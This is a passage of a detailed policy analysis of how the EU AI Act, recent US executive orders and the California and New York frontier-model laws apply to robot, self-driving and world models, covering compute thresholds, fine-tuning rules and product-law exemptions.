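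The safety duties apply to a higher tier of general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers at this tier get no exemption for releasing a model under an open licence. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

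Designation could matter for robots because the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and a model that calls a robot's walking and gripping functions is using tools. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the 10^25 FLOP presumption also applies only to them. A network that outputs only a path would stay outside this tier, even if it drove a million cars or took 10^26 FLOP to train, unless someone first showed that it was general-purpose.

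The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that developers of these models must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Ordinary crashes don't fit the definition or the list well. The duty to report incidents is broader, because the European Commission includes any model malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. If a robot guided by a systemic-risk model killed a worker because the model malfunctioned, the model's developer would have to report it, even if another company had built the robot.

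The 10^25 threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The text in force at the end of July still had 10^25. On the current trend, the leading robot models are passing that threshold about now. If it rose tenfold, the presumption would not apply to them until around 2028.

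### When a robotics firm trains someone else's model further

The European Commission treats a firm that modifies another company's model as the "provider" of the modified version, with a provider's duties, only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test for this is whether the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

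The table applies this rule to the earlier compute estimates, as if a different company had made each base model.

| Model | Base model (FLOP) | Further training (FLOP) | Further training as share of base | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineVLA's large Qwen model | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1% | No |
| Alpamayo 1.5, driving images only | 7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.4% | No |
| GR00T N1.5 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 21% | No |
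| Cosmos 3 Super | 2.7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 220% | Yes |

Only the world model passes. Its figure assumes that Nvidia trained the video half on as much data as it used for its first Cosmos models, but the model would still pass with a sixth as much. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now.

A robotics firm below the one-third threshold has no duties as a model provider. The base model's developer keeps its own duties, and the firm is entitled to the developer's documentation. Above the threshold, the firm's duties cover only what it changed, unless the base model carries systemic risk. In that case, the firm takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. If the base model's developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider, however little it changed.

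If a firm can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the base model took, the European Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. Oddly, a firm that gave an ordinary base model of unknown compute as much robot training as GR00T N1.5 had would become a provider, even though that training used less than a third of the compute that went into GR00T's actual base. With a systemic-risk base, the firm would need more than 30 times as much robot training to become a provider.

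Compute is also an odd measure of this kind of change, because a few days of training can turn a model that describes pictures into one that moves a robot arm while adding few FLOP. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study for the Commission's research centre, discusses measuring the change in behaviour by comparing the two versions' capabilities or individual answers. That would suit robotics better, though it would require tests that work for both versions.

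The one-third rule doesn't apply when a company modifies its own model. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Google DeepMind builds Gemini Robotics from Gemini, so the Commission may not consider the robot version a new model. Any duties that apply to that Gemini model, including systemic-risk duties, would then also apply to Gemini Robotics. A start-up that did the same training on another company's model could have no duties.

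### The four test cases

**Case 1, a driving model that outputs only a path or controls,** is almost certainly not a general-purpose AI model. It fails the output condition at any size, and even the largest model in Waymo's scaling study was far below the compute threshold. It could qualify only under the exception for models with unexpected generality. That exception probably doesn't cover the variety of tasks within driving, such as merging, parking and giving way to ambulances, because the Commission treats a chess model as narrow even though it handles both openings and endgames.

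**Case 2, a robot or driving model built on a language model,** is harder because such a model may generate text as well as control movement. Alpamayo's short explanations of its driving are generated text, and the criterion doesn't require the text to be long, varied or addressed to a person. The Commission likewise accepts that the sound-effects model generates language, although its speech is poor and drifts off topic. A driving model that explains itself in words therefore passes the output test, and Alpamayo also passes the compute test if the compute used to train its base model counts.

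A driving model that meets the criterion might still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, like the transcription model. That depends on whether it can still do the other things its base model could do. The European Commission said in earlier questions and answers that a model tuned to be especially good at one task or domain can still be general enough. The Qwen-Drive team reports that its driving system largely keeps its base model's general abilities, so it probably qualifies, while a model that can write only about lanes and pedestrians probably doesn't. Two driving models with the same design and compute could therefore be classified differently, and a firm would have to test for abilities that its customers will never use.

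Even if the model is general-purpose, the robotics or car company may not be its provider. Training another company's base model on the scale of GR00T falls below the one-third threshold, so the duties stay with the base model's developer. Much of Case 2 is therefore covered only in part, because that developer has duties for the underlying network but nobody has model duties for the training that taught it to move.

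**Case 3, a world model,** meets the criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate video from a text description. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1 7B is well above that compute threshold. A simulator that generates video only from earlier camera frames and steering commands doesn't meet the criterion as worded. But the European Commission doesn't apply the wording strictly. It says the image-sharpening model meets the criterion because it "can generate images", although such a model needs no text prompt. By the same reasoning, a simulator without text prompts might also count.

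On breadth, a simulator that can only show streets looks narrow, like the image-repair model. Cosmos 3 Super is a better candidate because it does much more than generate video. It may also reach the systemic-risk tier, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. Adding the estimates for its Qwen base and its video training gives 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under that threshold. But the Qwen estimate assumes 14 trillion tokens, and the Commission's annex includes two small language models trained on 36 trillion. With that much data, the base alone would have taken 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25. The available facts don't show whether the model reaches the threshold.

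It is also unclear whether the rules cover a world model that never leaves the company. The definition exempts models in research and development before they reach the market. But the European Commission also treats a general-purpose model as on the market if a firm uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Suppose a robotaxi company carried passengers in the EU and couldn't safely update its cars without testing the updates in its simulator. The simulator would arguably be essential to the service, but the company could answer that it is a development tool. The Commission's guidelines have no example close enough to settle the question.

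**Case 4, a large general model that can also guide robots,** is easy to classify as a general-purpose model. Gemini Robotics ER 2 outputs text and is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model by the same developer. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use doesn't change this, because the definition depends on what the model can do. The stricter duties apply if Gemini 3.5 Flash took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or if the Commission designates it. A chat model with no robotics training would be treated the same way if a customer connected it to a robot.

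### Do many physical tasks count as "distinct tasks"?

Some robot models may write no text but still fold shirts, load dishwashers and sort metal brackets, which are distinct tasks in everyday language. Article 3(63) doesn't limit tasks to mental ones, so such a model could count as general-purpose under the exception for general models that fail the criterion.

Burden and colleagues propose a test that would make this difficult. They start with 14 abilities, including navigation and "sensorimotor interaction" (sensing and moving), and narrow them to the four they think a general-purpose model needs: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave out physical skill because a model can do many demanding tasks without it. A model's level in each ability is the task difficulty at which it succeeds half the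 time. On this scale, a hundred chores that all require the same grasping skill would add very little to a model's breadth.

A robot could still show the four abilities through its actions. The study lists movement as a form of output, and says that competence in one form is enough and that movement will probably become more important as robotics advances. But it also says that some outputs are too restricted to reveal any of the abilities, and a steering angle may be one of them. In Gemini Robotics, the orchestrator does the planning, and it produces language anyway. The study is advice from outside experts, sets no pass mark and doesn't represent the Commission's position. Still, its approach and the Commission's examples suggest that being able to do many chores wouldn't be enough.

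### Is a test based on language and images a good one?

The best argument for the European Commission's criterion is that it's easy to apply. A small firm can check its compute and its outputs in an afternoon, whereas measuring abilities properly requires many tests and arguments about what a competent human would score. The criterion also suits the risks the systemic-risk tier addresses, because a model that can't produce language is unlikely to manipulate voters or write malicious code, even if it drives well.

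The test also affects more robot models than its wording suggests, because the most capable ones tend to be built from language models. Those base models are usually covered even when the finished robot model isn't. Including movement in the test would add duties mainly for networks that can do little except move.

The main objection is that the criterion depends on the type of output a model produces, while the definition concerns what the model can do. If two cars drive identically but one car's network also writes a sentence explaining each manoeuvre, only that network meets the criterion, although the explanation makes it easier to inspect. A firm could remove the text output before release and fall outside the criterion without changing how the car drives. The incentive is weak at the basic tier, because the duties are light and a narrow model is exempt from them anyway. It would be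 stronger for a model above 10^25 FLOP, where removing the text could also remove the presumption of systemic risk.

The criterion works worst for a large robot model that produces no words but can do many unrelated things, including things its developer never trained it to do. The Commission could still treat such a model as general-purpose, because Article 3(63) has no language requirement. It has also said it may add benchmarks to the criterion later. Until then, the developer would have to recognise that its model is general-purpose even though it does not meet the criterion.

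## How the EU AI Act treats AI inside vehicles and machines

The AI Act's chapter on high-risk AI covers systems rather than models, so a car's driving software can be high-risk even if the network inside it is much too narrow to be a general-purpose model. But for cars, and since July 2026 for most robots, a high-risk label triggers almost none of the Act's duties. The requirements have to come through vehicle or machinery law, which mostly doesn't include them yet.

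### What Article 2(2) leaves out

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two conditions under which Article 6(1) treats AI in products as high-risk. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body.

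The same test applies to both sections of Annex I, but the consequences differ. Section A lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A company that provides high-risk AI for one of these products must directly meet the Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security.

Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains, ships and, since July 2026, machinery. Article 2(2) limits what applies there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. Only these provisions apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product:

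- Article 6(1), the test for whether the AI is high-risk.
- Article 60a, which lets EU countries permit real-world testing.
- Articles 102 to 110, which amend the product laws.
- Articles 111 and 112, on systems already on the market and on reviews of the Act.

Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test schemes called regulatory sandboxes, also apply once the product law contains the Act's requirements. Articles 8 to 15 don't apply, so the Act doesn't directly require a carmaker to do anything about its driving software's training data, logs or human oversight.

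Summaries for the car industry can give the opposite impression. Automotive IQ's *EU AI Act Explained for Automotive* describes the Act as adding a "broader AI governance layer" to existing vehicle safety standards, and lists data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale among its subjects. One paragraph of the Commission's draft guidelines also states that high-risk products "are subject to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act", without distinguishing between the two sections.

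The confusion is understandable because safety-related vehicle AI is high-risk under the Act. Type approval always involves an outside authority, so this software meets the second condition. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, reports that the draft gives AI lane assistance as an example of a safety component. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to such systems. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), gave carmakers the same advice more than a year before the 2026 amendments.

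The Act can apply more directly to the less dangerous AI in a car than to the more dangerous AI. The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems, so a voice assistant with no safety role stays under the Act's general rules. For example, Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic audio.

### How the requirements reach vehicle approval

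Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amend the EU's two main regulations on vehicle approval and safety. They require the Commission to take the Act's Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts certain detailed rules concerning AI safety components under those regulations. Approval authorities would then check new vehicle types against the detailed rules. A carmaker would therefore have to meet a requirement on training data, for example, only after the Commission had written one into vehicle law.

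The instruction to take the requirements into account is weak and has no deadline. The Commission could consider the Act's logging requirement, decide that existing vehicle rules do enough, and add nothing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, added the same instruction to seven articles of aviation law, also without a deadline. In its recital 27, lawmakers wrote that Section B product laws "will, in due course," incorporate matching requirements, so they evidently thought most of this work was still to come.

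Article 60a, which the Omnibus added, is more immediately useful to developers. It lets an EU country set up a framework for testing high-risk AI in Section B products, such as driverless cars, under real conditions before the products go on sale. The developer and the responsible authority must agree on a test plan, and the country must notify the Commission before it puts the framework into effect. Authorities must also remove practical obstacles to testing, including obstacles to using public infrastructure. The tests are officially meant to check the AI against Articles 8 to 15, although those articles don't directly bind these products.

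### Machinery moves to Section B

Machinery was originally listed in Section A, so the Act's requirements would have applied directly to high-risk AI in factory robots. The European Union removed it from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B. It published this change on 24 July 2026, effective three days later. The change covers most robots because they legally count as machinery.

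In recital 42, the lawmakers explain that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and that they wanted a simpler framework for a sector with its own characteristics. To keep protection consistent with the Act, they required the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are detailed legislation that the EU's lawmakers authorise the Commission to adopt. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

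The guarantee is firmer for robots than for cars. The Commission has a deadline, and the new rules must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 instead of merely taking them into account. They must also reflect four other articles, on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Some of the Act's duties aren't on that list. Article 26 covers companies that use high-risk AI, and would have required a factory to assign competent people to oversee the AI. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide. The Commission doesn't have to include either duty in machinery law, although workplace-safety law still applies to the factory.

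To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send the delegated act to Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, by about the start of April 2028. They have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two. If either objected, the act wouldn't enter into force, and Section A would no longer provide a fallback.

Until there are AI standards specific to machinery, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. If a high-risk system follows those standards, authorities must presume that it meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption has little effect for now, because the Commission hasn't yet added those requirements.

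The AI Act's own standards are also late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the latest science to limit their liability. In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the AI Act's standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

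### Who wanted the move, and who objected

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, attribute the move to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which they say wanted simpler compliance and argued that it would make Europe more competitive. Both write for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed the change, so this is one side's account.

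Industry groups wanted lighter obligations. The ETUC describes a request from several industry associations to postpone independent assessment of AI in machines until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on the topic. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) sets out industry's concern that companies and authorities might interpret some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements differently. Those requests were about timing, so they don't show who proposed the move to Section B.

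The machinery change doesn't seem to have been part of the Commission's original plan. The title of its proposal, which Ahmadi and Haas cite, mentions amendments to the AI Act and the aviation regulation but not to the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council had to deal with the machinery amendment at short notice, and it remained contentious for a long time. Their negotiators reached a provisional deal on 6 May.

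Ståhl and Romani illustrate their objections with a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, that nobody knows how completely its protections will carry over, and that standards can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

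They are right that the Act already had ways to limit duplication. The Omnibus lists three, including one that lets manufacturers add AI risks to their existing risk-management systems. For the sectors that stayed in Section A, the EU chose to trim overlapping duties instead of moving them out. Their worry about what will carry over is also reasonable, at least until the Commission produces a text.

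They are less convincing when they blame the move for leaving workers without settled rules until August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for all AI in products, including those in Section A, from August 2027 to August 2028. The forklift's manufacturer would have had no high-risk duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move does add a different risk that the replacement rules will arrive late or be weaker.

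### What a carmaker and a robot maker must do, and when

| Period | Carmaker | Maker of factory humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Obtain vehicle type approval; no high-risk duties under the AI Act | Follow the Machinery Directive of 2006; no high-risk duties under the AI Act |
| 2027 | As before, unless the Commission adds AI requirements to vehicle law | Follow the Machinery Regulation from 20 January, with outside assessment of some machine-learning safety functions |
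| From 2 August 2028 | Safety-related AI becomes formally high-risk, but duties depend on what vehicle law then contains | Meet the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation if the robot's AI is high-risk |

Either company may have other duties under the Act in the meantime. If its product talks or generates other synthetic content, Article 50 may apply. Products on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark such content. If the company provides a general-purpose model, the Commission has been able to enforce the model rules against it since August 2026.

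A humanoid's AI might not be high-risk even in 2028. Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, so most machines don't meet the condition of outside assessment. But the Machinery Regulation requires it for certain machine-learning systems. For systems built into a machine, the entry covers those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, as quoted by IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy. Industry representatives say the meaning still isn't settled. One open question is whether the entry covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

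Suppose a humanoid robot uses a trained network to move its arms, and a separate conventional controller stops the arms when a person comes too close. The network could injure someone if it malfunctioned, so it could count as a safety component. But the controller performs the safety function, so the entry on self-evolving systems wouldn't apply. Unless the robot needed outside assessment for some other reason, its AI wouldn't be high-risk, and the Commission's new requirements wouldn't cover it. Self-driving software can't avoid outside assessment this way, because every vehicle type needs approval.

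Robots already on the market in August 2028 may not get the grace period that the AI Act gives other high-risk AI systems. Under Article 111, new copies of an existing high-risk system can stay outside the Act's high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. But the AI requirements for robot makers will be in the Machinery Regulation, so the Commission would have to settle in its delegated act whether the grace period applies to them. This matters a lot for robots because a company can keep selling the same body while replacing the model that controls it.

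### Robots that aren't machinery

The European Commission's draft guidelines list the other kinds of product in Annex I. Surgical robots count as medical devices and robot toys as toys, both in Section A. If their AI is high-risk, the Act's requirements will apply directly from August 2028. Drones come under aviation law and robotaxis under vehicle law, both in Section B.

A hospital could therefore have a surgical robot whose maker must follow the AI Act directly and a humanoid porter whose maker does not have to, even if both robots run on the same base model. This difference may shrink, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where Section A product laws already give equivalent protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited.

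It is harder to tell which law applies to home robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, can cover machinery that consumers use, so a robot isn't excluded just because it is sold to households. But the regulation does exclude domestic appliances covered by EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, which is in Section A. It is still unlikely to be high-risk, because the Commission expects many smart home appliances to fail at least one of the conditions for that status. Since July 2026, an outside assessment that a product needs only because of radio interference no longer counts towards meeting those conditions.

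A humanoid that does housework could plausibly count as either machinery or a domestic appliance. If it is machinery and its AI is high-risk, it would have to meet the requirements that the Commission must write by 2028. If it is an appliance, it would be in Section A, but the high-risk rules would probably not apply, even though it is heavier than a vacuum cleaner and can do more damage.

The Act doesn't apply to AI that companies or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a purely military robot is outside both sections.

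### Do the model duties survive inside a car or robot?

The wording of the Act strongly suggests that Article 2(2) covers only AI systems, not models. If it also covered models, putting a general-purpose model in a car might cancel the model developer's duties for that use, because the rules on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) aren't among the provisions that Article 2(2) preserves.

Article 2(2) limits which rules apply to "AI systems classified as high-risk". In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, Article 1 lists the rules on high-risk systems separately from the rules on general-purpose models. Article 2(1) likewise separates companies that market AI systems from those that market general-purpose models. The Act never classifies a model as high-risk, so there is no obvious way to apply Article 2(2) to one.

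The Act's other exemptions support this reading. The research and development exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models", so the lawmakers named models when they wanted to exempt them. Article 2(12) is an even closer parallel because it exempts most open-source AI systems but doesn't mention models, whose developers keep some duties even under an open licence.

In 2026, the European Union considered general-purpose models inside regulated products and removed the AI system, but not the model, from the Commission's supervision. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company or group of companies makes both the system and its general-purpose model, unless the system is in an Annex I product. Recital 31 confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. If Google sold a humanoid robot running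 on Gemini, national authorities would supervise the robot and the Commission would supervise Gemini.

A carmaker could answer that a model inside a car is part of the system, and that under Article 2(2) only the articles it lists apply. Recital 42 gives a robot maker some support, because it says the Act's application to "those machines" should be limited, and a machine includes everything inside it. But the recital refers back to Article 2(2) and can't widen it. The aim of avoiding duplication adds little support, since machinery law has no equivalent of the copyright policy or the training summary.

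A company that trains a general-purpose model and uses it only in its own cars can more plausibly argue that it never placed a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) rejects this argument, citing recital 97. If a company builds its own model into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as on the market. The exception for inessential internal processes wouldn't cover a model that drives the company's cars.

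A robotaxi operator could take this argument further, because it sells neither the model nor the car. Article 2(1) covers companies that put AI *systems* into service, including for their own use, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The operator's duties would therefore depend largely on recital 97, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. A court might still decide that carrying paying passengers counts as supplying the model for use in the EU. Any company that keeps its model inside its own service could make the operator's argument, so it doesn't really depend on Article 2(2).

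The better reading is that the model duties still apply. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents discusses the duties for the agent as a system separately from those for the model behind it. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives carmakers similar advice in *GPAI Obligations Under the EU AI Act*, a notice on the website of the business association EACC. It warns that automotive companies using, fine-tuning or developing broadly capable models should promptly check their role and documentation.

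The duties that still apply also help carmakers and robot makers get information. Article 25(4) doesn't apply to Section B products, so it doesn't require a model's supplier to sign an agreement to share what the manufacturer needs. But the European Commission says the developer of a general-purpose model must still tell the manufacturer enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the model isn't general-purpose, the manufacturer has to negotiate for that information.

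The Act therefore imposes neither model duties nor direct high-risk duties for a driving model that outputs only a path (Case 1), which leaves almost all regulation to vehicle law. When a robot or car uses a model built on a language model (Case 2), the base model's developer keeps any model duties, and product law governs the finished machine. Article 2(2) is unlikely to affect a world model that stays in the developer's data centre (Case 3), because the model isn't part of the vehicle. The developer of a large general model (Case 4) keeps its model duties whether a customer connects the model to a chatbot, a surgical robot or a forklift.

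## US definitions of a frontier model

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models. The definitions now in use come from California, New York and a June 2026 executive order. Both states set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure used in a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". A model had to meet four conditions:

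- Its training used broad data and, generally, self-supervision.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model stayed in the category even if its developer added safeguards against these uses.

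The parameter condition alone would have excluded many robot and driving models. The largest model in Waymo's scaling study has 118 million parameters and Alpamayo 1.5's backbone has 8.2 billion, though Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion, would have met the condition. The last condition suits driving models even less, because it concerns models that are dangerous when they do a task well, and a driving model is mostly dangerous when it makes mistakes.

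Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of adversarial tests. The Commerce Department was supposed to write detailed technical conditions for this duty. Until it did, the duty applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

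Read literally, "any model" would have covered a driving model of that size, however narrow. But the duty applied to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, so a carmaker could have argued that it wasn't developing one. The question never mattered in practice because no known driving model came near 10^26.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The order had no separate threshold for robots, but the 10^23 figure would have covered GR00T N1.5, counting the base model's training compute. The order is therefore an American precedent for giving one field its own compute threshold, although compute would still be a poor guide to crash risk at a lower threshold.

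Companies also had to report large computing clusters. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast networking, roughly the combined peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size takes about a month to perform 10^26 operations. A robotaxi company with such a cluster would have had to report it even if it trained only small driving models.

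President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several departments to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are good enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order has no compute threshold, parameter count or breadth requirement.

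Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that the section creating this arrangement doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The order doesn't mention vehicles or robots. A network that outputs only a path would score zero on a hacking test, so it would fall outside the category even if it took 10^27 FLOP to train. A robot model built on a strong language model could conceivably qualify if it kept the language model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but its ability to move a robot wouldn't count.

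The administration worked out the details in a separate framework, which it finalised in August but hasn't published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at White House meetings, reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) gave the same conditions, and both reported that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

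These reports differ slightly from the order. Their phrase "national security risks" probably refers only to hacking, because the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, though a broader reading could include a robot model with military uses. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the covered models as "general-purpose". That description is Conner's own and appears in neither the order nor the press accounts of the framework.

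The closed-source condition matters for robotics because Nvidia lets anyone download its Alpamayo and Cosmos models. According to Axios, the framework excludes such models however capable they are. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies in August that they were considering including open-weight models, whose developers make the trained parameters public.

The text of the framework, the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model all remain secret. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public didn't know. A robotics company outside the select group can't read the framework to work out whether it applies,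 so it has to ask the government.

Officials can keep their testing methods secret and still disclose which models they test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points to export controls, which for decades have combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified assessments. An equally simple number for hacking ability may be harder to find, but the government could at least publish the type of capability and the rough level it has in mind. Most robotics companies would then know that they were well below that level.

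### Export controls on named models

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the controls as a ban on foreigners using it. In practice, the controls forced both models off the market, and the Center for American Progress recounts that the public lost access altogether.

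Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, Anthropic said the department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request. Both Anthropic models were available again on 1 July, and OpenAI got approval for a broad release about a week later.

Conner calls the result a licensing system in all but name, a view many critics share. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted from Politico. Some critics, including the Center for American Progress, accept that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center thinks another administration might have done the same, but it wants public criteria and review by the courts.

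This episode provides no general definition to test the four cases against, because the department acted against particular models from one company, and the request to OpenAI also concerned a particular release. Officials could in principle do the same to a robot model without first showing that it was large or general. But hacking ability prompted the dispute, all the models involved were large language models, and nothing about the episode suggests that the department was thinking about robots or cars.

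*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### California and New York

The state laws are public, so a company can read them and work out where it stands. California's SB 53 starts with a "foundation model" and then adds a compute threshold. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the three parts of the first definition. A foundation model is:

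- trained on a broad data set;
- "designed for generality of output"; and
- adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count too, a developer can't get under the threshold by switching number formats. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition of a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".

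A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, smaller frontier developers have to publish only a less demanding transparency report. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small robotics subsidiary of a very large company still meets the revenue threshold.

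The "designed for" condition could matter for robots. The EU definition depends on what a model can competently do, whatever its developer intended, while California's depends partly on what the developer was trying to build. If a company set out to make a warehouse robot and the model was unexpectedly good at many other things, the EU could treat it as general-purpose, but the company could argue that it never met California's definition. Design documents and advertising would be obvious evidence in such a dispute. Google DeepMind's advertisement that one model can control anything from a tabletop arm to a humanoid would support the argument that the model does meet the definition.

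The meaning of "generality of output" is unclear for a model that produces only movement. It could mean many kinds of output, such as text, images and sound, or one kind with very varied content. It probably doesn't just mean being useful for many tasks, because the third condition already covers that. There is therefore a decent case that a robot model that can fold shirts and load dishwashers is adaptable, but a weaker case that its output is general.

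New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act also defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers brought it closer to California's law and replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, even if they were trained elsewhere.

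According to JD Supra's summary, an earlier version of the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. That version also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Waymo uses distillation to make models small enough for its cars.

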